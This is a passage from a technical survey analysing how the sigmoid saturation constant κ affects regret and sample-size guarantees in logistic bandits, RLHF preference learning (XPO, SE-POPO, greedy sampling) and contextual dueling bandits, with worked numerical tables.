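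Exponential constants can remain in the term for the transitory phase. This term depends on what Abeille and colleagues call detrimental actions, which are much worse than the best action and almost always produce a no, so they add a lot of regret and provide little information. Actions with positive scores do not add to this term, because the sigmoid is concave there and the quadratic term in the expansion of the regret is negative. With at most K detrimental actions, the term is of order d² + dK, and if the actions fill a ball, it grows only as a power of d. In the worst case, however, it is d² times the largest inverse slope at θ* over all actions. Abeille and colleagues cite a 2019 construction by Shi Dong, Tengyu Ma and Benjamin Van Roy in which κ is so large compared with T that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than T.

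The same progression appears in richer models. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, replace the linear score with a neural network and give two algorithms, one with √κ in the leading term of its regret bound and the other with 1/√κ*. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) allows more than two outcomes. The leading term of its regret bound is proportional to √(T/κ*), and κ remains in a term that grows like (log T)².

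### Algorithms that use each label once

Maximum likelihood uses all past labels in every round, so the computation per round keeps growing. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) achieves the optimal leading regret term with computation per round that grows only like (log t)². Its basic algorithm begins with forced exploration, for a number of rounds proportional to κ, until the plausible scores for each action differ by at most 1. By self-concordance, the plausible slopes for an action then agree to within a factor of e. Because of this forced exploration, κ remains in a lower-order regret term, κd²(log T)².

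Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, need no warm-up. Their one-pass algorithm uses each label to update an estimate and a d × d matrix, then discards the label, so the computation per round stays constant. The leading term of the regret bound is again d√(T/κ*), and κd² remains in a term that grows only logarithmically with T. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) notes that a one-pass bound of this kind stays sublinear in T as long as κ grows more slowly than T.

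Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran simulations with κ equal to 21, 137 and 963. The amount of computation their algorithm needed per round did not depend on κ, whereas a competing method that only occasionally updates its estimate needed more as κ grew. The method with the lowest regret used maximum likelihood and needed the most computation. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a similar update to Bradley–Terry reward models.

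### When only the final choice matters

A company may test several versions of a web page and then deploy one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, measure success in such cases by simple regret, which is how far the final recommendation after exploration falls short of the best action. For a finite number of actions, they prove a lower bound on simple regret that rises as the total regret during exploration falls, because a learner that avoids inferior actions gathers little evidence about them.

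In *Learning What to Recommend*, Liu and colleagues study simple regret in logistic bandits, again measured in probability. In the worst case, it is at least of order d/√(Tκ*), provided T exceeds a multiple of d²κ*. Their algorithm MULOG matches this rate up to logarithmic factors by always picking the action with the largest slope-weighted uncertainty. THATS, a randomized algorithm that needs less computation, has an extra factor of √d in its bound. In both algorithms' bounds, the κ for the whole class remains in a term that shrinks like T^(−3/4), faster than the leading term.

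The lower bound uses actions whose scores all lie within ε of the same large value, so none of them is very informative. The parameter vector contains d hidden signs, and each sign the learner gets wrong lowers the score by 2ε/d and the probability by about 2ε/(dκ*). If ε is about d√(κ*/T), T labels are too few to determine the signs reliably. The final recommendation then falls short of the best action by about ε in score and ε/κ* in probability, or about d/√(Tκ*).

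Informative actions can make the problem much easier, even if they are poor choices. Liu and colleagues simulated 128 actions in a saturated region around a score of 4, then added 14 actions with scores near 0. A label at a score of 0 carries about 14 times as much information about the score as a label at 4. With the extra actions, MULOG and THATS usually reduced simple regret to 0.01 in a few hundred rounds, compared with several thousand without them. Algorithms that minimize total regret avoid such actions, because each use lowers the expected number of yes labels by about 0.5 compared with an action that scores near 4.

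### When the target is the score or the parameter

If we measure simple regret in reward, κ* moves from the denominator to the numerator, so d/√(Tκ*) becomes d√(κ*/T) in Liu and colleagues' construction. The table compares the two for 10 features and a million labels, leaving out constants.

| Score of the best action | κ* | Shortfall in probability | Shortfall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
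| 3 | 22 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.0008 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 2,983 | 0.0002 | 0.55 |

Raising the best score from 0 to 8 makes the shortfall in probability 27 times smaller and the shortfall in score 27 times larger. The same conversion applies to total regret, so for a learner that stays close to the best action, regret of d√(T/κ*) in probability corresponds to about d√(Tκ*) in reward.

Estimating θ* is difficult for the same reason. Faury and colleagues observe that a learner that keeps picking actions closely aligned with a long θ* learns little about the length of θ*. The learner can still have low regret in probability, because the best action gets a yes more than 99.9% of the time whether its score is 8 or 12. So low regret in probability is not evidence that the fitted scores are accurate.

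The constant can also return to a bound on regret measured in probability if the proof relies on bounding the error in the scores. In *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, Bae and Lee (2026) consider a learner that chooses from K actions in each round. Their algorithm discards actions by comparing estimated scores, so the analysis has to bound the error in x·θ*. This gives regret of order κ√(dT) + κ^2.5·d^2.5. An earlier algorithm by Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues has no κ in its leading term, but it requires the features to vary in every direction, an assumption that Bae and Lee remove. Their leading term also has √d in place of d, but κ√(dT) is smaller than d√T only when d exceeds κ², which means more than a million features if κ is 1,000.

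Regret in reward and regret in probability differ much less when the probability is that of beating the best action. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses this measure for a learner that shows people two actions at a time, and proves that regret in reward is between 4 and κ times regret in probability. The upper limit is far from tight, since for R = 8 the ratio is never more than about 16, while κ is 2,983. A small shortfall in reward corresponds to a margin near zero, where the sigmoid is steep. The ratio grows with the shortfall because the sigmoid is concave above zero, but even a shortfall of 8 lowers the chance of beating the best action by almost ½, which gives a ratio of about 16.

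## How does the constant enter guarantees for learning from human feedback?

Theorems about RLHF usually bound a policy's shortfall in reward, which is the average true reward of some target policy, such as the best one, minus that of the policy the algorithm returns. The proof divides by the sigmoid's slope and doesn't multiply by it later, so κ remains in the bound. In logistic bandits, κ mostly cancels because regret is measured in probability, and the proof therefore multiplies by the slope after dividing by it.

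### From comparisons to a policy's shortfall

The proof first uses a likelihood argument to bound the error in preference probabilities, then uses the inverse slope to convert that bound into one on the margin error over the compared pairs, and finally uses a coverage coefficient to convert the margin error into a shortfall. Zhan and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits well and judges each policy by its worst-case advantage over a reference policy.

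The likelihood argument behind the MLE guarantee also covers the other functions that the algorithm keeps. Suppose the class has N functions and the algorithm keeps those whose log-likelihood is within 2 log(N/α) of the highest. With probability at least 1 − α, the true reward function is among them, and every function kept satisfies

average D² ≤ 4 log(N/α)/n.

The constant κ enters at the next step. Zhan and colleagues assume that every reward function in the class takes values between 0 and r_max, so R = r_max for true and fitted margins alike. They then apply the mean value theorem to the difference in probability, which gives

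average δ² ≤ 4κ² log(N/α)/n.

For the last step, write A*(π) for the true average reward of policy π minus that of the reference policy, and A_r(π) for the same difference under a candidate reward function r. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

(A*(target) − A_r(target)) / √(average δ² of r on the compared pairs),

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the amount by which r underrates the target relative to the reference.

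This numerator also bounds the shortfall. The true reward function is in the set, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at most its true advantage A*(chosen). That score is also at least the target's worst-case score, which is A_r(target) for some r in the set. Hence

shortfall = A*(target) − A*(chosen) ≤ A*(target) − A_r(target) ≤ C√(average δ²) ≤ 2Cκ√(log(N/α)/n).

To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, it is enough to have n ≥ 4C²κ² log(N/α)/ε².

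One factor of κ in this sample size comes from the proof and can be removed without changing the algorithm. The angle derivation goes from D² to the margin without using the difference in probability, which replaces 4κ² with 2π²κ. For C = 10, ε = 1, a million candidates and a 5% failure probability, both bounds require about 170,000 comparisons at R = 1. At R = 5, the bound with κ² requires 152 million and the bound with κ requires 5 million.

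### What the coverage coefficient measures

Suppose the target policy always gives response A. The first source of compared responses gives A once in 100 prompts, and the second source, which is also the reference, never does. If a reward model underrates A by 1 and is otherwise exact, its root-mean-square margin error on the data is 0.1. Its estimate of the target's advantage over the reference is off by 1, which is 10 times the margin error, so C is at least 10.

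C can't be larger here, because Zhan and colleagues show that when the reference is the second source, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio of the target's probability of a response to the first source's, which is 100 in this example. A restricted class can make C much smaller, because comparisons of other responses then also constrain the reward of A.

These ratios grow quickly with length. If the target is twice as likely as the data source to make each of 20 choices in a sequence, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. In standard reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step, guarantees can depend on the per-step ratio. Zhan and colleagues prove that such guarantees are impossible in general when people compare whole trajectories, even if the reward is a sum over steps.

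The guarantee needs coverage only of the target policy because the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it judges each policy by its worst case. Zhu and colleagues use four responses to show how an algorithm without pessimism can fail. The true rewards are −0.9 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. The reward is linear, and the feature that separates A from B also separates D from C. People compare A with B many times, but B with C only once.

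B wins that single comparison with probability about 27%. When it does, the MLE overrates the feature that A and B share, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses A instead of D, losing 1 unit of reward. Further comparisons of A with B do not help. A pessimistic algorithm can still find D, since the comparisons of A with B show how much better D is than C. No margin in this example exceeds 1.1, so saturation is not the cause of this failure.

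### The linear case

Zhu and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most L and parameter vectors have length at most B. Rewards then lie between −LB and LB, so the largest possible margin is 2LB. Their constant is

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)),

which is 1/κ with R = 2LB. The statement of their lemma for pairwise comparisons has LB in the exponents, but its proof uses 2LB, as does their later theorem for rankings split into pairs. The difference matters because the bound with LB would need only about the square root of the exponential factor.

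Their proof starts from the curvature of the log-loss, which is at least γ for every pair. Let E be the root-mean-square margin error on the data. Up to numerical constants and a regularization term, the curvature gives

γE² ≤ E × √((d + log(1/α))/n),

where d is the number of features. The square root bounds the effect of label noise on the slope of the loss at the true parameters. Dividing by γE gives an error proportional to κ and a sample size proportional to κ².

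This proof never divides a probability error by the sigmoid's slope, but it loses a factor of κ when it bounds the noise. The bound uses only the fact that a label differs from its probability by at most 1, which overstates the squared noise of the most lopsided pairs by a factor of about κ, much as Hoeffding's inequality does. Weighting the comparisons by their label variance, as Faury and colleagues did for logistic bandits, would leave a single κ in the leading term of the sample size.

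In the linear case, the coverage coefficient is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the target's average feature vector minus a reference vector and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x of the compared pairs. It is large when v points in a direction in which compared responses rarely differ.

Zhan and colleagues note that their exponential factor is e^(2r_max), while that of Zhu and colleagues is e^(4LB). Most of this apparent gain comes from notation, because both factors are e^(2R) in terms of the largest margin R. A real difference remains when the length limits allow larger margins than can actually occur. For example, L = 1 and B = 8 allow margins up to 16, for which κ² is about 79 trillion. But if the feature vectors of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 0.5, no margin can exceed 4, and κ² is about 3,200.

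Zhu and colleagues describe their pessimistic method as optimal up to a constant factor, which is true for a fixed reward range, but that factor includes κ. Their lower bound on the shortfall is proportional to √(d/n) and contains no γ, because its construction uses only preferences weaker than about 55 to 45. The lower bound therefore can't show whether κ is necessary.

Their results for rankings show that such constants can be misleading. When annotators rank K responses, developers can maximize the likelihood of the whole ranking or split it into pairs and fit those. The bound for the first method has a factor of e^(4R) in the sample size, as well as a high power of K, while the bound for the second has κ². Yet the first method has the smaller error in large samples, and it also did in simulations with rankings of 4 and 9 items.

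### Exploration and the doubled exponent

Offline guarantees are weak when the data source rarely produces good responses. XPO (exploratory preference optimization), a version of DPO by Xie and colleagues, addresses this by gathering new comparisons. After each round, it refits the policy by log-loss, with an added term that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses and so makes other responses more likely.

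Their coverage coefficient, called coverability, doesn't depend on which responses the reference model produces. It is the smallest number C_cov for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C_cov times the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, even if the reference model produces the better one only once in a million attempts.

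After T rounds, the shortfall in KL-regularized reward is at most of order

(V + R)e^(2R) √(C_cov log(N/α)/T),

up to logarithms of T, where N is now the number of policies. The true rewards lie between 0 and R, and V is the largest absolute implicit reward in the class, where the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). The range of the policy class therefore enters only linearly, while the true range is in the exponent.

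The resulting factor of e^(4R) in the number of rounds has twice the exponent of the factor in the offline theorems. The doubling comes from a lemma that converts probability errors to margin errors when the fitted margin may lie outside the true range. Its proof treats fitted margins up to 2R as one case and applies the smallest slope on [−2R, 2R], about e^(−2R), to all of them.

Moving the boundary from 2R to R + 1 removes the doubling. Up to R + 1, the slope is at least ¼e^(−(R+1)). If the fitted margin is beyond R + 1, the two probabilities differ by at least ¼e^(−(R+1)), because the sigmoid rises at least that steeply over a full unit of margin. In both cases, the margin error is at most a constant times (V + R)e^R times the probability error, and the number of rounds grows like e^(2R).

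Using self-concordance to go directly from Hellinger distance to the margin removes a further factor of e^R, and the rest of the proof can stay the same. At R = 5, these two changes reduce the exponential factor in the number of rounds from 485 million to about 150.

The table writes the published results with the same R, the largest margin between two responses to one prompt. It leaves out coverage, dimension and polynomial factors.

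| Theorem | Assumption in the paper | R | Factor in the shortfall | Factor in the sample size | Sample-size factor at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, pairs | Feature length ≤ L, parameter length ≤ B | 2LB | κ | κ² | 22,600 |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole rankings | Same | 2LB | e^(2R) | e^(4R) | 485 million |
| Zhan and colleagues | All rewards in the class between 0 and r_max | r_max | κ | κ² | 22,600 |
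| Xie and colleagues | True rewards between 0 and R_max | R_max | e^(2R) | e^(4R) | 485 million |

With the sharper steps described above, the sample size in every row except the one for whole rankings would have a factor of order e^R, about 150 at R = 5. The remaining factor reflects a worst case over the compared pairs, which Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm avoids by changing which responses people compare.

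### When the loose constant is part of the algorithm

A loose κ weakens Zhan and colleagues' guarantee but does not change the policy their algorithm returns, because the algorithm uses only the likelihood to decide which reward functions to keep.

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm requires the constant κ as an input. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each policy's estimated reward, and the theorem makes that penalty proportional to κ. At R = 5, that penalty is about 12 times larger than one proportional to √κ. If the penalty is too large, the algorithm favors well-covered policies even when the data are good enough to justify a better one.

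In XPO, the looseness has the opposite effect, because the theorem sets the weight of the exploration term proportional to e^(−2R). With the sharper conversion, the weight would be proportional to e^(−R/2), which is about 1,800 times larger at R = 5. A developer who followed the published formula would explore far less than one who used the sharper conversion.

### Comparing single steps

For tasks with many steps, Zhan and colleagues also consider asking people to compare individual actions instead of whole trajectories. They assume that people judge each action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. The relevant range is then the largest difference that one action can make to that total. In the earlier 20-step example, κ was about 485 million for comparing whole trajectories. It is 9.5 for comparing actions if no single action changes the achievable total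 by more than 2.

The theorem defines this smaller constant using a cap b on the absolute value of the advantage, which is an action's value minus the best action's value. True advantages under the optimal policy are never positive, so two of them differ by at most b. But the paper's assumption also allows candidate functions with positive values, and a candidate's values can then differ by as much as 2b. The stated constant is therefore guaranteed to be valid only if the class excludes functions with positive advantages.

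The approach is also harder for annotators, who have to anticipate optimal play after each action. The guarantee further requires near-ties between the best action and the others to be rare.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

Some recent papers have no visible exponential factor in the reward range because they fix the range at 1. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the preference probability is σ(Δ), with no scale factor inside the sigmoid. Their offline theorem requires

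n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) C₀ log(N/α)/ε,

where η = 1/β is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight and C₀ measures how well the data cover the reference policy. The + 1 in the exponent is all that remains of the sigmoid's inverse slope, and it multiplies the sample size by only 2.7.

The assumption behind this small number is strong, because it implies that no response can be preferred to another more than 73.1% of the time. In the example about the South African president, an annotator would have at least a 26.9% chance of preferring the answer that names the wrong person. An annotator would also have at least that chance of preferring an empty page to a correct proof.

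If the assumption holds, no reward model can predict new labels with an expected accuracy above 73.1% or an expected log-loss below 0.582 nats. Better performance on a large held-out set would show that some margins exceed 1.

Rescaling the rewards does not avoid the problem here either. If rewards run from 0 to 8 and are divided by 8, the preference probability becomes σ(8Δ), where Δ is the difference between two rescaled rewards. This function is as saturated at Δ = 1 as the original sigmoid is at a difference of 8.

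Wang, Hong and Wang's 2026 paper on greedy sampling makes the same assumption, so its leading constant is only about 177. At R = 8, the same proof step would give a constant of 6κ², or about 53 million.

### The reward range and the strength of the KL penalty

The sample size in Wu and colleagues' theorem grows like 1/ε, whereas the bounds of Zhan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues grow like 1/ε². The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes the objective smooth. A policy that is optimal for slightly wrong rewards is therefore close to the true optimum, and its shortfall is proportional to the square of the reward error. The proof bounds the shortfall by η times the variance of the reward error across responses to the same prompt, so per-prompt shifts have no effect.

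The penalty also makes explicit exploration unnecessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for each response is between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference model's, so the policy can still produce any response that the reference model can. Wu and colleagues call their method greedy sampling because it uses the policy that is optimal for the current MLE. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T, but the bound has a factor of e^η. They leave open whether that factor is necessary. In their simulations with η = 1, greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods with an exploration bonus.

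For rewards with range R, the probability ratio lies between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β). A bound for greedy sampling then has two exponential factors. The factor e^(R/β) accounts for responses that the reference model rarely produces, and a power of e^R accounts for sigmoid saturation. Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, reduces the first factor but not the second. At R = 5, raising β from 0.5 to 5 lowers e^(R/β) from about 22,000 to 2.7, while κ stays at 150.

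XPO's bound, by contrast, has no factor of e^(R/β), so it remains useful when the penalty is weak and the policy can move far from the reference model. But it has a factor of e^(4R) and the slower 1/ε² rate. If the proof for greedy sampling used κ² to account for saturation, its combined factor would be about e^(R/β + 2R), which exceeds e^(4R) whenever β is below ½, for any reward range.

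## Can choosing the comparisons well remove the exponential factor?

Suppose two responses have a true margin of 8. With n labels on that pair, an efficient estimate of the margin has a variance of about 2,983/n. Suppose three other responses divide the margin into four steps of 2. With n/4 labels on each step, each step's estimate has a variance of about 38/n, and the sum of the four has a variance of about 152/n. To reach a standard error of 0.5, the direct comparison needs about 11,900 labels and the four steps need about 610 in total.

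With k equal steps across a margin of R, the variance is

k²(2 + e^(R/k) + e^(−R/k))/n.

One factor of k appears because the errors of k steps add up, and the other because each step gets only 1/k of the labels. For R = 8, this gives the following values.

| Steps | Margin of each step | Variance times n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,983 |
| 2 | 4 | 226 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 4 | 2 | 152 |
| 8 | 1 | 326 |
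| 16 | 0.5 | 1,089 |

Very small steps waste labels, because the sigmoid is close to its steepest at a margin of 1 and dividing further only adds errors. The best step size is about 2.4 for any R, and it gives a variance of about 2.3R²/n, which grows with the square of the range instead of exponentially. At R = 16, the variance is 8.9 million/n for the direct comparison and 610/n for eight steps of 2. The exponential lower bound for a single pair still holds, but it applies only to labels on the pair itself.

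The method needs responses of intermediate reward, and the learner has to find them without knowing the rewards. Win rates help, since a response that wins 88% of its comparisons with another is about 2 units better. But a question with one correct answer may have no intermediate responses, only the correct answer and many wrong ones far below it in reward. Then the learner can't measure the margin in steps unless a restricted reward class links that margin to comparisons of other responses.

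### Why a weak comparator teaches little

A learner that only needs a good policy can use the same idea without measuring any margin. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10. Against a response with a reward of 0, they win 99.966% and 99.995% of the time, a difference of 0.03 percentage points. If the learner compares them directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a majority of three labels identifies it with 96% probability.

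Some online RLHF methods take one response from the current policy and the other from the original reference model. Chen and colleagues argue that this stalls learning because, as the current policy improves, it wins almost every comparison, even when its response is mediocre. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore regularly replaces the policy that supplies the second response (the comparator).

Within an interval, the comparator stays fixed. In each round, the current policy and the comparator each produce a response to a new prompt, and an annotator picks one. The algorithm then refits the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for the new policy's expected win rate against the comparator. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try responses that might win more often. At the end of the interval, a random mixture of all the interval's policies becomes the next comparator.

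Because the bonus concerns win rates, the analysis of an interval never requires dividing by the sigmoid's slope. Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the policy's average win rate against the comparator is below the best policy's by at most order √(d log(N/α)/T), up to logarithms of T and a term for the KL penalty. N is again the number of reward functions, and d is the number of features in a model of the preference probabilities.

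### From win rates to rewards

If the comparator is weak, a small gap in win rate can correspond to a large gap in reward. Suppose R = 8, the best response's reward is 8 units above the comparator's, and the policy's is 7 units above. The reward gap between the best response and the policy's is 1, but their win rates differ by only 0.0006, so the reward gap is about 1,700 times the win-rate gap.

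Chen and colleagues' main lemma says that this cannot happen when the policy's response is at most 1 unit better than the comparator's. In that case,

shortfall in reward ≤ 20R × shortfall in win rate.

Under that condition, the policy's response wins at most 73.1% of the time. If the best response wins at least 80% of the time, the win rates differ by more than 1/20, and the inequality holds because the shortfall in reward is at most R. The same argument works if the policy's response wins less than 45% of the time, because the best response wins at least half the time against any response, so the win rates again differ by at least 1/20. In the remaining case, both margins lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.149, so dividing by the slope introduces a factor of less than 7.

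The lemma also shows why the comparator improves. Suppose the comparator's response is at most g below the best response, where g is at least 2, and the new policy's response is more than g − 1 below the best. The new response is then less than 1 unit better than the comparator's, so the lemma applies. Its shortfall in reward is more than 1, so its shortfall in win rate is more than 1/(20R). The average shortfall in win rate is small, so this can happen on only a small fraction of prompts. On the others, the comparator gets at least 1 unit closer to the best response in each interval, until it is within 1 unit after about R intervals.

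The comparator often improves faster. For example, suppose there are five responses with rewards from 0 to 8, and each interval eliminates every response whose win rate is more than 5 percentage points below the best response's.

| Reward | Win rate against a comparator at 0 | Win rate against a comparator at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
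| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

SE-POPO eliminates the responses at 0 and 2 in the first interval. Even if it then settles on the response at 4, in the next interval it eliminates everything except the best response. If the only responses were those at 0 and 8, it would find the better one in the first interval. So SE-POPO can work without intermediate responses, and it needs a better comparator only when intermediate responses compete with the best one.

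The final sample size is of order

dR⁷ log(N/α)/ε²

for an average shortfall in reward of ε, up to further logarithmic factors. To see where the seventh power comes from, write s for the bound on the average shortfall in win rate in one interval. The fraction of prompts on which the comparator fails to improve is at most of order Rs. Over R intervals these fractions add up to R²s, and each failure can cost up to R in reward, which gives a shortfall of order R³s. Since s shrinks like √(d/T), each interval needs about dR⁶/ε² comparisons, and there are R intervals.

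At R = 8, R⁷ is about 2.1 million, while the factor of e^(4R) in XPO's published bound is about 8 × 10¹³. Part of that difference comes from loose steps in XPO's proof. If the policy class has a range similar to R, the sharper conversion from Hellinger distance to margins would reduce XPO's factor to about R²e^R, leaving out constants and coverage. That is about 191,000 at R = 8, and it exceeds R⁷ only from about R = 13. For moderate ranges, a better proof could therefore help as much as a better choice of comparator.

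### Linear preference probabilities

The theorem assumes that every preference probability in the class is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Bradley–Terry models with linear rewards do not generally satisfy this, because they put the weighted sum inside a sigmoid. Suppose the reward is w times the response's length in words, where w is unknown. A response t words longer than the other then wins with probability σ(wt). Each value of w gives a different S-shaped curve, and no finite set of fixed features can produce all these curves as weighted sums.

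Apart from limits on the size of the features and weights, a finite class of N candidates can always satisfy the assumption by using each candidate's predicted probability as a feature. But then d equals N, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N instead of log N.

Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a complexity coefficient, which measures how large the errors in win rate on new pairs can be when the squared errors on earlier pairs are small. They do not show that this coefficient stays polynomial in R for Bradley–Terry models with linear or neural-network rewards. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* cites a 2025 result by Bakhtiari and colleagues that a related coefficient, the global eluder dimension, necessarily grows with κ when a linear score is inside a sigmoid. This doesn't settle whether Chen and colleagues' coefficient also grows with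 κ, but it means the exponential factor could return through that coefficient.

The theorem also measures reward without a KL penalty and requires the penalty's weight β to shrink faster than 1/√T. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference model must be bounded, which is a milder condition. If the reference model gives the best response to each prompt once in a million attempts, the divergence is only about 13.8 nats.

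### The Llama-3-8B experiments

Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3-8B for three iterations with each of SE-POPO, XPO and iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. A reward model supplied the preference labels. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for response length.

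| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Win rate on held-out prompts, judged by the training reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.10 | 8.28 | 72.37% |
| XPO | 38.23 | 8.21 | 73.01% |
| SE-POPO | 40.12 | 8.39 | 73.33% |

SE-POPO has the highest score in each column, but the differences on held-out prompts are less than a percentage point. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval performance to choose the strength of the exploration bonus for XPO and SE-POPO, so the comparison with DPO on that benchmark is biased toward these two methods.

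These results do not test the comparator schedule from the theorem, because all three methods in the implementation draw both responses from the latest policy and differ only in the bonus. The implementation also uses a simplified bonus, which lowers the probability of the comparator's responses without sampling new responses from the policy being trained. Chen and colleagues found such sampling too slow, and they prove that the simplification changes the bonus by at most a term proportional to β.

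A separate experiment with iterative DPO does vary the comparator. In one version both responses come from the current policy, and in the other the second response comes from the initial model. After three iterations, the win rates against the initial model were 91.24% for the first version and 89.44% for the second. The published table lists average rewards of −2.63 and −0.02, respectively, which contradicts the paper's claim that the initial model is the worse comparator. These two rewards are probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy.

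Neither experiment measures how the number of comparisons needed depends on R. One could measure this by multiplying the reward model's scores by several constants, simulating Bradley–Terry labels at each scale, and counting the comparisons needed to reach the same shortfall.

### Two good actions make an informative pair

Two papers from September 2026 study the same problem in dueling bandits, where the learner chooses both actions in each comparison. Both papers measure regret in reward and count the shortfalls of both actions, so a learner can keep regret low and still make informative comparisons. If the two actions are 0.3 and 0.5 below the best one, the margin between them is only 0.2. The margin never exceeds the sum of the two shortfalls, so a learner with low regret mostly compares actions where the sigmoid is steep.

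Zhang and colleagues point out that low regret for one action does not prevent saturation. If the learner pairs the best action with one that is 8 units worse, it has no regret on the first action, but the comparison is saturated. In logistic bandits, the alternative is fixed, so the comparison can be saturated even when the learner always picks the best action.

Earlier algorithms for linear rewards with d features, such as those of Aadirupa Saha and of Viktor Bengs and colleagues, have regret bounds of order κd√T. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) traces this kind of dependence on κ to the matrix that records the information from past comparisons. Its first algorithm weights every comparison in that matrix by the smallest slope of the sigmoid, so at R = 8 a comparison between two equally good actions gets 1/746 of the weight that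 its own slope would give it. A refined version, RCDB-S, instead weights each comparison by an estimated lower bound on its local slope. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading term of its regret is of order dR^(3/2)√T, without κ. RCDB-S extends the slope weighting of Faury and colleagues to pairs, but it requires linear rewards with known features.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SI-CDB, works with general reward classes. In each round it

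1. fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood and picks the action a with the highest fitted reward;
2. keeps every reward function whose log-loss is close to the lowest;
3. picks the second action b, together with a function r from that set, to maximize r̂(b) + 2[(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))].

The term in square brackets is how much larger b's margin over a is under r than under r̂. Suppose a has a fitted reward of 5, b has 4 and c has 1, and the data leave the margin between a and b uncertain by 1 in each direction and that between a and c by 1.5. As the second action, b scores 4 + 2 = 6, c scores 1 + 3 = 4 and a itself scores 5. The algorithm therefore compares a with b, which has a high fitted reward and an uncertain margin.

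The proof relies on the factor of 2. As long as the true reward function is in the set, the combined shortfall of the two actions is at most the margin error of r̂ on the chosen pair plus twice that of r. When both errors are small, both actions are therefore nearly optimal, so the comparison was not saturated. The proof fixes a threshold u and splits the rounds by whether either error exceeds it. If neither does, the true and fitted margins are all at most 4u, so the proof can use the slope at 4u instead of the slope at R. In the other rounds it uses the smallest slope, but it shows that there are few such rounds.

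For linear rewards, the regret is of order

d√(RT) + d²R²κ²,

up to logarithms. The leading term has no exponential factor, but κ² remains in the other term. With R = 8 and 10 features, the leading term becomes the larger one only after roughly 10¹⁸ rounds, so the theorem describes the long run and guarantees little for realistic amounts of data. The algorithm is also expensive, because each round requires an exact fit and a joint search over actions and reward functions.

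### Choosing both actions together

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* proposes GINOP, which also keeps all reward functions with nearly the lowest log-loss. It picks the two actions jointly, maximizing

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a,b),

where ω(a,b) is the largest disagreement about their margin between any two functions in the set. In the example above, ω is 2 for a and b and 3 for a and c. The pair a and b scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, the pair a and c scores 9, and a paired with itself scores 10 because its margin is always zero. GINOP therefore also compares a with b.

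The average shortfall of the chosen pair is at most its uncertainty ω(a,b). To bound the sum of these uncertainties, the paper introduces a locally sensitive eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each new pair, some reward function has a small total excess log-loss on the earlier pairs but a large squared margin error, weighted by the local slope, on the new one. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d, up to logarithms and a factor linear in R, and does not grow with κ.

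The relevant slope is the one at the optimal pair, which is the best action paired with itself. Its margin is zero and its slope is ¼, whatever the reward range. The resulting regret for linear rewards is of order

d√T + κd³,

leaving out logarithms and powers of R. The leading term matches a 2024 lower bound of order d√T by Li, Zhao and Gu. The lower bound does not show that the κd³ term is necessary. With R = 8 and 10 features, the leading term overtakes it after about 90 billion rounds, far sooner than in Zhang and colleagues' bound but still beyond any dataset of human preferences.

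In simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear rewards. The largest possible margin was 4, so κ was at most 57. With 10 features, κd³ could be as large as 57,000, while the total regret over 2,000 rounds cannot exceed 8,000. The theorem therefore does not explain the good performance at this scale, although the simulations are still evidence for the algorithm.

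The two papers disagree about a method for avoiding κ that Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues adapt it, but *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* objects that Bakhtiari and colleagues need accurate estimates for every action and check only the actions that the learner chose. This objection does not seem to affect Zhang and colleagues' result, because their regret bound involves only margin errors on the chosen pair.

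### Good policies and accurate margins

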